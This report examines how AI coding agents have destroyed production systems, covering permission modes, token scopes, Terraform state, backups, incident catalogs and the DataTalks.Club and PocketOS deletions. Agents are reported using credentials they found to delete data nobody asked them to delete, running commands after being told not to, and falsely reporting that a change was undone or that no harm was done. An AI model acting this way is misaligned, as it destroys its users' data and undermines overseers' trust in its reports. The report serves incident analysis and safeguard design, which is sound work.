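# Damage done by AI agents to real systems: what recovery cost and which checks would have prevented it

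## How agents come to hold destructive power, and how recovery is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) or API calls (requests that one program sends to another), and respond to their results. People use agents to write code, run servers and manage files. That work requires access to real systems, and since 2025 agents have used such access to delete databases, wipe personal files and cause outages. In February 2026, for example, a coding agent destroyed the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, a site that runs data courses. The database's automatic snapshots were lost too, as alexeyondata recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Most of the terms needed to describe such cases come from system administration.

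### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

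Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide each step among three layers: the model chooses an action, the harness checks the request against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system or a remote service carries it out. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, so there is always a chance to stop a command after the model requests it. A pre-execution check is any test, limit or approval applied between the request and its execution.

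The prompt has a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, warns that an instruction such as "don't push" can disappear in the process. Users who need a hard guarantee can write a deny rule, which the harness enforces whatever the conversation contains.

### The user's permissions and the tokens on disk

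Agents mostly inherit their power from their users. A coding agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so its commands have the same rights as that person's own. Willison, a software developer who writes about these tools, pointed out in 2025 that an agent with a shell can do anything its user could do by typing. Claude Code, at least in its most cautious mode, asks before its file tools leave the folder where the user started it. But according to Anthropic's security documentation, a shell command that the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

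A sandbox limits what a running command can do. The operating system enforces those limits, so they hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. Claude Code has a sandbox, but it is off by default. When it is on, a command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user adds. By default, the command can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.

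Those files extend the agent's reach beyond the laptop. A credential, or token, is a secret that lets whoever holds it act on a system. Developers keep tokens in configuration files so that scripts can log in unattended. The service receiving the token cannot distinguish a script from an agent. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that at Railway, a cloud hosting company, a program authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. Automated deployment depends on this process.

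A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, so it limits what anyone can do with a stolen or borrowed token. Railway's broadest token gives access to everything in a customer's account, across every workspace. Narrower tokens cover a single workspace, a single project, or just one environment within a project. Railway also supports OAuth, a login method in which the user grants an outside application specific permissions. Under the security principle of least privilege, a user or program should get only the permissions its task needs, so an agent that updates a test website should get a token for only that website's test environment. An account-wide token would expand the blast radius, meaning everything that a single action can damage, to the whole account.

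An agent can do damage without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, perhaps by using a credential it found. It may mistake a shared resource for a disposable test copy. An attacker may manipulate it through text it reads, or the model may have goals of its own. Anthropic tuned its safeguards mainly to the first two cases because it had seen real examples of them in internal testing.

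### Approval modes

How much an agent may do before a person has to answer depends on a setting. Claude Code's modes are typical of the range.

| Mode | What runs without a person's answer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder, and a fixed set of read-only commands |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and commands such as `rm` (delete) and `mv` (move) inside the working folder |
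| plan | Research and exploration; edits normally wait until the user approves a written plan |
| auto | Whatever a second model, the classifier, lets through, plus reads and most edits in the working folder |
| dontAsk | Read-only work and actions that the user allowed in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |

Willison calls the last kind "YOLO mode" and notes that every major coding agent has a version of it. Even in this mode, Claude Code still asks for permission before a few actions, such as running `rm -rf ~`, which erases the user's home folder. But that check covers only the commands `rm` and `rmdir`, so a different program that deletes the same folder can run without triggering it.

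Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users start a quarter of interactive sessions in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and that users who do see prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people still read the prompts. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

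The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer looking at a live database might well be more careful. But that does not readily explain why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, since the stakes had not changed. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions at the company, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose remark by the user as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans only in August 2026. Before that, new sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen otherwise.

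### Production, staging and Terraform

Software teams usually run at least two copies of a system. Production is the live copy that customers use, and staging is where the team tries changes first. The separation protects production only if accounts and tokens enforce it. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows production and staging are different even when the API treats them alike, while an agent often lacks that knowledge or has it wrong.

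Many teams no longer set up servers by hand. They describe the servers, networks and databases they want in text files, and a tool creates them. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool of this kind, and three of its commands matter here. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* sets them out:

- `terraform plan` compares the description with what exists and lists the changes needed. It changes nothing.
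- `terraform apply` makes a plan, shows it, asks for confirmation and then carries it out. An option skips the confirmation.
- `terraform destroy` removes every object that Terraform manages in the current working directory and workspace. It too asks first by default.

To do any of this, Terraform needs a record of which real object belongs to which line of the description, and it keeps that record in a state file. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server called "foo" in the text files that corresponds to a machine with the identifier i-abcd1234 at a cloud provider. Terraform acts on whatever state file it is given.

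By default, Terraform keeps the inventory in a state file on one computer, but HashiCorp's *State* advises teams to store it remotely. If an engineer moves to a new laptop without the file, Terraform has no record of the running servers, and `plan` proposes to create them all again. If `apply` creates some duplicates before someone copies the old file over, a `destroy` meant for the duplicates will target production, because those are the servers the old file lists. The command is the same whichever file is in place, so reading it would not reveal which servers it will delete.

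HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform plan -destroy` previews a destroy by listing everything it would remove, without removing anything. The same page notes that people typically will not want to destroy long-lived objects in production. Claude Code's auto mode now blocks `terraform destroy` by default, along with any `apply` of a plan that would destroy resources.

### Snapshots, independent backups and soft delete

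A snapshot is a stored copy of a database or disk at one moment. Cloud providers make snapshots automatically and cheaply, and they protect well against a failed disk or a botched update. But the provider often files them under the database they came from, so a request to delete the database may delete them too. An independent backup is a copy that the command or credential that destroys the original cannot delete. Whether the copy is in the same building or on another continent, it is independent only if the agent's token cannot erase it.

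Soft delete needs no second copy of the data. The system marks the data as deleted, hides it, and waits for a fixed period before erasing it. Until then, anyone with the right access can reverse the deletion. Railway waits 48 hours. The delay protects data only from the kinds of deletion the provider applies it to. Railway at first applied it to volumes (its storage disks) that users deleted in its dashboard, while deletions through the API took effect at once. It has since extended the delay to the API.

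### Recovery time and the recovery point gap

Two numbers describe how bad a deletion was. Recovery time runs from the damage until the service works again. The recovery point gap is the amount of data lost because it was written after the last usable copy.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop copies its database every night at 02:00. An agent deletes the database at 17:00. Staff restore it from the copy, and the shop reopens at 21:00.

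- Recovery time: 17:00 to 21:00, or 4 hours.
- Recovery point gap: 02:00 to 17:00, or 15 hours.

The shop could sell nothing for four hours. The restored database is also missing fifteen hours of orders, going back to the early morning, and staff will have to piece them together from payment records and confirmation emails, if they can.

Reducing downtime does not necessarily reduce data loss, or vice versa. A quicker team might have reopened the shop at 18:00 but would still have lost fifteen hours of orders. Hourly copies would have limited the loss to at most an hour of orders, but the restore would have taken just as long. If the 02:00 copy was a snapshot that was deleted along with the database, and the newest independent backup was a week old, a week of orders would have been lost. With soft delete, someone who noticed at 17:20 could have undone the deletion within minutes and lost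 no stored orders.

Engineers more often see these quantities as targets that an organization sets in advance. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable delay before service returns, and the recovery point objective as the longest acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered. NIST, the US standards institute, adds a maximum tolerable downtime in its contingency planning guide for federal agencies. The recovery time objective has to fit within that maximum, and the guide treats tolerable data loss separately. If the shop had allowed itself two hours of downtime and a day of lost data, it would have missed the downtime target and met the data loss target.

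### Preventing damage and undoing it

NIST's guide treats preventive controls and recovery strategies as separate steps of planning, and the distinction is useful for agents too. Pre-execution checks, such as approval prompts and classifiers, lower the chance that a destructive command runs. Narrow token scopes also lower it, because the service refuses requests outside the scope. Soft delete and independent backups make the command easier to undo but no less likely to run.

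Checks and backups also fail for different reasons. A check fails when a tired person approves a destructive command, or when the command takes a route that the check does not cover. A backup fails when it is destroyed along with the original data, or when nobody has tested restoring it and the first attempt goes wrong. A team that relies only on checks needs them to work every time, over what may be thousands of commands. If it relies only on backups, each mistake will still cause hours of downtime and lost data.

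When Anthropic graded agent sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A good backup can restore the deleted rows, but a leak can't be undone, so the only useful protection against it is one that acts before the command runs.

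## What the public record of agent incidents contains and leaves out

The public learns about damage by AI agents from postmortems, bug reports, victims' posts and news stories. Several research groups have gathered these accounts into collections, some with hundreds of cases. The collections are a good guide to the kinds of damage agents do, but a much poorer one to how often it happens or what it costs.

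### What each collection counts

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures and the press. The search found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a working link and a verbatim quotation to support it.

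Most of the records involve no damage. In 285 of them, a researcher or vendor disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of those caused real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The remaining 92 are safety failures, in which something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of these caused real harm.

The 92 include more than accidents like the one at DataTalks.Club. The Registry also covers physical machines that run on non-generative AI, and its breakdowns imply that these account for 44 of the 92. In another 10, the AI did not take the action itself. The other 38 are cases in which a system built on generative AI acted and no attacker was involved, and 34 of those involved real harm.

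Bug reports are closer to everyday work. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue". For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which cut the number to 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. They did not read the issues the models rejected, so any safety failures among those are missing from the count.

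Al Hasan and Biswas define a safety failure as unintended harm during ordinary, well-meant use, so their 547 cases cover much more than deletions. In one case, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change.

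Each failure has a severity rating from 1, for a trivial matter of style, to 5, for immediate and irreversible harm such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. A 4 means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair. Of the 547 failures, 326 scored 4 or 5. Over 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

The newest of these collections, from November 2026, belongs to ROGUE-AI, a project that also rebuilds and reruns incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had AI agents search the web for cases first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. A case qualified if an agent built on a language model used a tool to take an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The search produced 253 incidents, and the team excluded those that it could not verify, that did not result from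 the agent's own choice, or that nobody could reproduce without training a model. Of the 199 left, 72 caused harm in real use, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. A language model scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. METR found 18 cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. Companies shared the other 2 anonymously.

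METR's list covers cases where an agent cheats on a task and hides it, even if nothing breaks, but not cases where an agent wipes a production database because it mistakes it for a test copy, however bad the damage. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, but it listed only the most interesting cases.

Adding the totals would count some events twice. For example, the Registry and the ROGUE-AI catalog both include the July 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's production database.

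### Accidents in the wild and attacks in demonstrations

Of the 72 ROGUE-AI incidents that did harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. Ten cases involved data disclosure, and ten involved containment breaches, in which an agent gets out of the environment meant to hold it.

The most common cause, in 23 of the 72 cases, was that the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or payee. The DataTalks.Club deletion is one of these. Wang and colleagues call the next most common cause, with 21 cases, unchecked authority. In these cases the agent did roughly what its user had asked, but took a high-impact step that would have required a confirmation or a limit in a human process. In 10 more cases the agent went outside its scope to pursue its goal, and in 7 it broke an explicit instruction.

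Language models assigned these labels. When another model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases but on the cause in only 55, so the split between causes is fairly rough. The labelers' guide also allowed "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. An agent that deleted the wrong database without asking anyone would count under "wrong target", so the figure of 21 probably understates how often a confirmation or a narrower permission was missing.

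By contrast, 88 of the researchers' 89 demonstrations involved an attacker, and 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild involved prompt injection.

Part of this gap may exist because victims usually notice a wiped database quickly but may never learn that one was copied. The catalog may therefore be missing many successful attacks. Even so, a filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found none in the 62 accidents.

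### Why the counts give no failure rate

The number of incidents in a collection depends on three quantities:

incidents found = agent runs × chance of a harmful failure per run × chance that a failure becomes public and the researchers find it

Calculating the middle term, the failure rate, requires the other two terms, and none of the collections has either.

In the ROGUE-AI catalog, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This rise alone doesn't show that agents became more dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use them. If people gave agents six times as many tasks, the count would rise about sixfold with no change in reliability, and if they gave them twenty times as many, the same rise would mean that each run had become much safer. Greater press interest could also raise the count by itself. Kumar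 and colleagues note the same difficulty in aviation, where NASA warns that reports to its voluntary safety reporting system cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of problems or a stable trend.

About 3% of the GitHub issues (547 of 16,586) described a confirmed safety failure, but that doesn't show how often agents cause such failures either, because users who had no trouble had little reason to open an issue. The concentration of failures in bug fixing and setup may partly reflect how often people use coding agents for those tasks.

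The counts also depend on who publishes. A generative system took the action in 336 of the Registry's records, and 24% of these involved real harm. One security research site supplied 75 of these records, none with real harm. Excluding that site raises the share with real harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they probably missed cases reported in other languages. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

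Companies that publish more can look worse. The ROGUE-AI catalog has 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 11 involving Microsoft's. Wang and colleagues think these numbers likely reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

People also tend to report dramatic incidents. A deleted company database makes the news, but hardly anyone writes about a deleted folder that took five minutes to restore. A command that a safeguard blocked is even less likely to become public. As a result, the collections consist largely of cases where safeguards failed or did not exist, so they cannot show how often safeguards work.

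The same 336 records, for example, are not strong evidence that approval prompts prevent harm. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those where a person had to approve a consequential step. But the 8% comes from just 25 records, and 23 of them describe weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed or demonstrated without harming anyone. The other 2 describe real events, and both events did harm.

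### Missing costs and safeguards

The collections contain little information on what recovery cost. Kumar and colleagues created a category for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources reported it. Too few also reported whether the damage was reversible. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. Al Hasan and Biswas count consequences such as data loss, but they rely on what users chose to write in bug reports.

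Wang and colleagues found that reports also seldom include the agent's model and version, its standing instructions, or the conversation and tool output that preceded the harmful action. A reader may learn that an agent deleted a database but not what the agent had just read about it. Figures for downtime, lost data, labour and money therefore have to come from the few incidents that someone involved described in detail.

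### How far to trust a headline

Wang and colleagues had an AI agent check each of their 253 records against the most detailed source it could open. It confirmed 168 without changes and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted 2 records, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

This suggests that the basic event in a report is more reliable than the details. If a story claims that a certain model deleted a certain number of records, the deletion probably happened, but the number and the model need checking. The 30% figure doesn't mean that the press gets that share of such stories wrong, because AI agents compiled the incident records and may have introduced some of the errors.

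One of the two contradicted records concerns *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition. In mid-October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished second season had disappeared about five weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that the agent had deleted them all beyond recovery. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary of Aftonbladet's story, says that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that point and did not know of the AI claim.

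Other outlets covered the story the same day, some more cautiously than others. Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026) called the incident a technical breakdown in its headline, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) reported in its headline that an agent had been blamed.

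TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had deleted the season, with no AI involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The finding was public by 15 October, but that day Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* still blamed an agent in its headline and opening sentence, and gave TV4's conclusion further down. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, mentioned human error below the headline, but the article itself stated as fact that an agent had deleted the season. Four days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, opened with the denial.

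TV4's conclusion carries more weight than what the unnamed sources said, because TV4 investigated the loss and a named executive backed its account. But the account is much less complete than a postmortem, since Priestley gives no detail on who deleted the files, how, or why the backup failed.

Nobody disputes that the edited season was lost and the raw footage survived. The production team has to edit every episode again, and the launch has moved to 2027. Estimates of the lost work range from weeks (Prada) to many hundreds of days (Örn). These could both be true if several editors worked in parallel, but neither figure appears to have been measured. Because there was no working backup, the team would have had to redo the same work whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

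### Ranking the sources

Wang and colleagues ranked evidence by type of source when they chose which incidents to rebuild. The table lists these types in the same order, from strongest to weakest, and adds the main strengths and weaknesses of each.

| Kind of source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-party postmortem | The writer ran the system and can consult its logs | The writer may leave out embarrassing details |
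| Vendor's confirmation | The vendor can check its own records | It may confirm the event without explaining it |
| Security advisory or CVE entry (a numbered listing in a public catalog of software flaws) | It describes the flaw precisely | The flaw may never have harmed anyone |
| Researcher's disclosure | Others can often repeat the steps | It may describe only what could happen |
| Victim's account | The victim knows the loss at first hand | The victim may not be able to see the provider's systems |
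| News alone | It can bring out events that nobody else has published | It may depend on unnamed sources |

Only 29 of the 199 eligible incidents are documented solely by news reports. The source ranking makes sense for establishing what happened and why, but less so for the cost of recovery. A victim usually knows better than the vendor how many hours the repair took and which data was never recovered, and a security advisory is unlikely to cover either. The most useful accounts come from people who ran the damaged system and had to repair it, as in the DataTalks.Club case.

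Victims sometimes quote the agent's own explanation of what it did, but such explanations are weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues reran incidents with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

A catalog entry that only repeats a news story adds no independent evidence, so citing both counts the same evidence twice. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that groups news reports into incidents. One of its entries, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even the Registry's verbatim quotations establish only that a source made a claim, not that every detail of it is correct.

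## Three production databases deleted by coding agents

In three of the best-documented incidents, a coding agent deleted a production database and the person who depended on it wrote a detailed account. The databases belonged to DataTalks.Club (February 2026), PocketOS (April 2026) and SaaStr (July 2025). Each owner had good reason at some point to think the data was permanently lost, but all three recovered it from copies they had not known about or had wrongly given up on.

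### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club and runs its course platform without other developers. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it. The platform's database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described its deletion in early March in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and later in the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

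On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving another of his websites, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The course platform already ran there under Terraform. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project for the new site. He refused because a single project would let the two sites share a private network and a bastion host, the machine through which an administrator reaches the others, saving perhaps $5 to $10 a month. But with a single project, a Terraform command intended for the new site could also change the course platform.

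Grigorev let Claude Code run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six. He had recently changed laptops and assumed that the state file was in remote storage, but it was still on the old machine, so the plan was to build everything again. By the time he understood this, Claude Code was already applying the plan, because he had started it in the mode that skips permission prompts. He interrupted it, but Terraform had already created some duplicate resources.

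To clean up, he told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find the new resources and delete only those. In the interview he recalled also telling it to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. While the agent worked, he archived the Terraform folder on the old laptop and copied the archive across. He then told the agent about the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. He thought the deletions had finished, but they had not.

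The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's record now covered the production platform instead of the duplicates. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This reasoning would have been correct before the state file changed, and Grigorev found it logical and did not stop the agent.

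At about 11 p.m. the course site stopped loading. The database was gone, along with the private network, the cluster that ran the site, the load balancers that distribute its traffic, and the bastion host.

Two confirmation steps could have interrupted the command, but both were off. Claude Code was skipping its prompts, and Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's prompt too. He might well have approved the command anyway, since he saw the agent's announcement and agreed with it. He had also not turned on AWS's deletion protection, which prevents a database from being deleted until someone switches the setting off. His development and production systems shared one state file, so a single command could destroy both.

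Grigorev was calm at first because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., but the AWS console no longer listed any snapshots. Its event log showed that AWS had taken the latest one on schedule, but he could not open it. The automatic snapshots had disappeared with the database. He had not known this would happen, and he had never fully tested a restore.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan under which AWS promises to reply to production emergencies within an hour. This added about 10% to his AWS bill. An engineer answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the API request had been to delete everything, including snapshots. But AWS still had a snapshot that wasn't visible from Grigorev's account.

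AWS took most of the next day to make that snapshot available. The engineer spent up to an hour on the phone with Grigorev and then passed the case to an internal team. In the meantime, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly with Terraform. AWS restored the snapshot to his account at about 10 p.m. on Friday. He created a new database from it, found 1,943,200 rows in the table of student answers, and brought the site back online. By his timeline, recovery took about 23 hours, which he rounds to 24, and most of that was waiting for AWS.

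It is less clear how much recent data was lost. If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. on Thursday, it lacked up to 21 hours of student submissions. Grigorev mentions no such loss and writes that all the homework assignments were visible. Without the hidden copy, he would have lost far more. He was already thinking about how to rescue the data engineering course in progress, but he expected the records of older courses to be unrecoverable.

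Some catalogs omit the data's recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, lists the data as lost, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* mentions that AWS restored a snapshot.

Grigorev blames himself. In the newsletter he wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he assumed existed. He had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy`, which removed the last human review of the change. He told Rootly that Claude was not at fault, since he saw the command coming and let it run. But he also thought he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `destroy`. The only fact he lacked to prevent the accident was that the agent had unpacked the file.

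While AWS worked on the restoration, he began changing the setup:

- The Terraform state file is now in S3, AWS's file storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.
- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database by default. Someone with the right access can still switch these protections off.
- A nightly job exports the database to S3 as files that Terraform does not manage. S3 keeps earlier versions of them if something deletes or overwrites the current ones.
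- At about 3 a.m. each night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. It keeps that copy until the next night's copy has passed the same check.
- Claude Code no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and types the commands himself.

He also gave the new site its own Terraform project, as Claude Code had first suggested. He kept both projects in one AWS account, because running separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. The exported files would survive another `terraform destroy`, but probably not an agent that used his full AWS credentials to delete files in S3.

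### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that rental companies, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X while the data was still missing. Railway responded a few days later in a post by Abdelwahab. The two accounts largely agree on how the deletion happened but differ on who was responsible.

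The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains for its services.

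The agent used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API. The request specified one volume, which turned out to hold the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the request, which contained an identifier but didn't name an environment. As with `terraform destroy`, a person reading only the command could not have known that it would affect production.

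Crane writes that two sets of instructions should have prevented this, one built into Cursor and one that PocketOS had written for the project. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover Railway volumes. The rule was clearly meant to prevent this kind of damage, but neither set of instructions could block a request.

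The volume's backups disappeared with it, because wiping a volume on Railway deletes all of its backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists this as a limitation of the feature. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

#### When it happened and how long recovery took

News reports and catalogs disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, a Friday, which puts it on 24 April. The AI Incident Database uses the same date. In the ABC News story *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) describes Sunday as the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post instead of the deletion.

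Leib also reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the announcement with the date 27 April. Both dates could be right if Crane posted on Sunday evening in the United States, when it was already Monday in Europe.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the production volume | Crane |
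| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts two Railway executives publicly on X | Crane |
| Saturday 25 April, morning | Rental firms have customers arriving but no record of their bookings | Crane |
| Saturday, over 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the rest | Crane |
| Sunday 26 April or Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Leib; Tom's Hardware |

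The OECD entry on the case lists a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS had loaded the old backup, so its customers could use the software again, without the last three months of data. Crane did not record exactly when the service returned. The missing data took about two days to come back.

Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Crane agreed, and praised Cooper for acting as soon as he found out. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's original post, in which Cooper replied to the first alert that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Perhaps the two men only spoke directly on Sunday. The 30 minutes is a fair indication of how quickly Railway could restore the data once the right person was working on it, but it doesn't include the two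 days before that.

PocketOS's customers did a lot of manual work in those two days. Crane spent Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records at Stripe (a payment processor), calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that problem to take weeks to fix, but Railway later recovered the data, which may have made much of the work unnecessary. Someone may then have had to merge the recovered database with anything customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend.

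#### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules, as vendors recommend, and that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He also cites an earlier case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent acknowledged an order to run nothing and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce any real limit.

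Crane is harsher on Railway because its API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, it kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its tokens allowed far more than their owners realized. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes.

The token had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make it obvious which scope to choose. But he maintains that the right scope existed, while Crane's post claims that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource.

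Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on environments. *Public API* describes a project token that works in only one environment of one project, so an agent with a staging token could not have touched production. Crane has a stronger case on operations. A Railway customer, 0xsikipon, found in September 2026 that project tokens can create and delete volumes but not rename them (*Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*). If PocketOS needed its token for production domains, a project token for production might still have been able to delete the database.

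OAuth tokens are more restricted. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a customer posting as brezzy1337 described a token that could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that it must be an OAuth token without administrator permission, because personal tokens skip the check for that permission. The customer had asked for much the same thing as Crane, a way to limit ordinary tokens to particular operations.

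The parties also describe the API call differently. Railway calls it a legacy endpoint, an old entry point that lacked the 48-hour delay on deletions made in the dashboard. But ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still included an example of deleting a volume, with a warning that the deletion was permanent. The agent apparently never saw the warning, since it wrote in the explanation Crane quotes that it had not read Railway's documentation.

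A Railway customer had reported the same problem on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described finding two volumes attached to one database, trying to remove the spare with `volumeDelete`, and deleting the one with the production data by mistake. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

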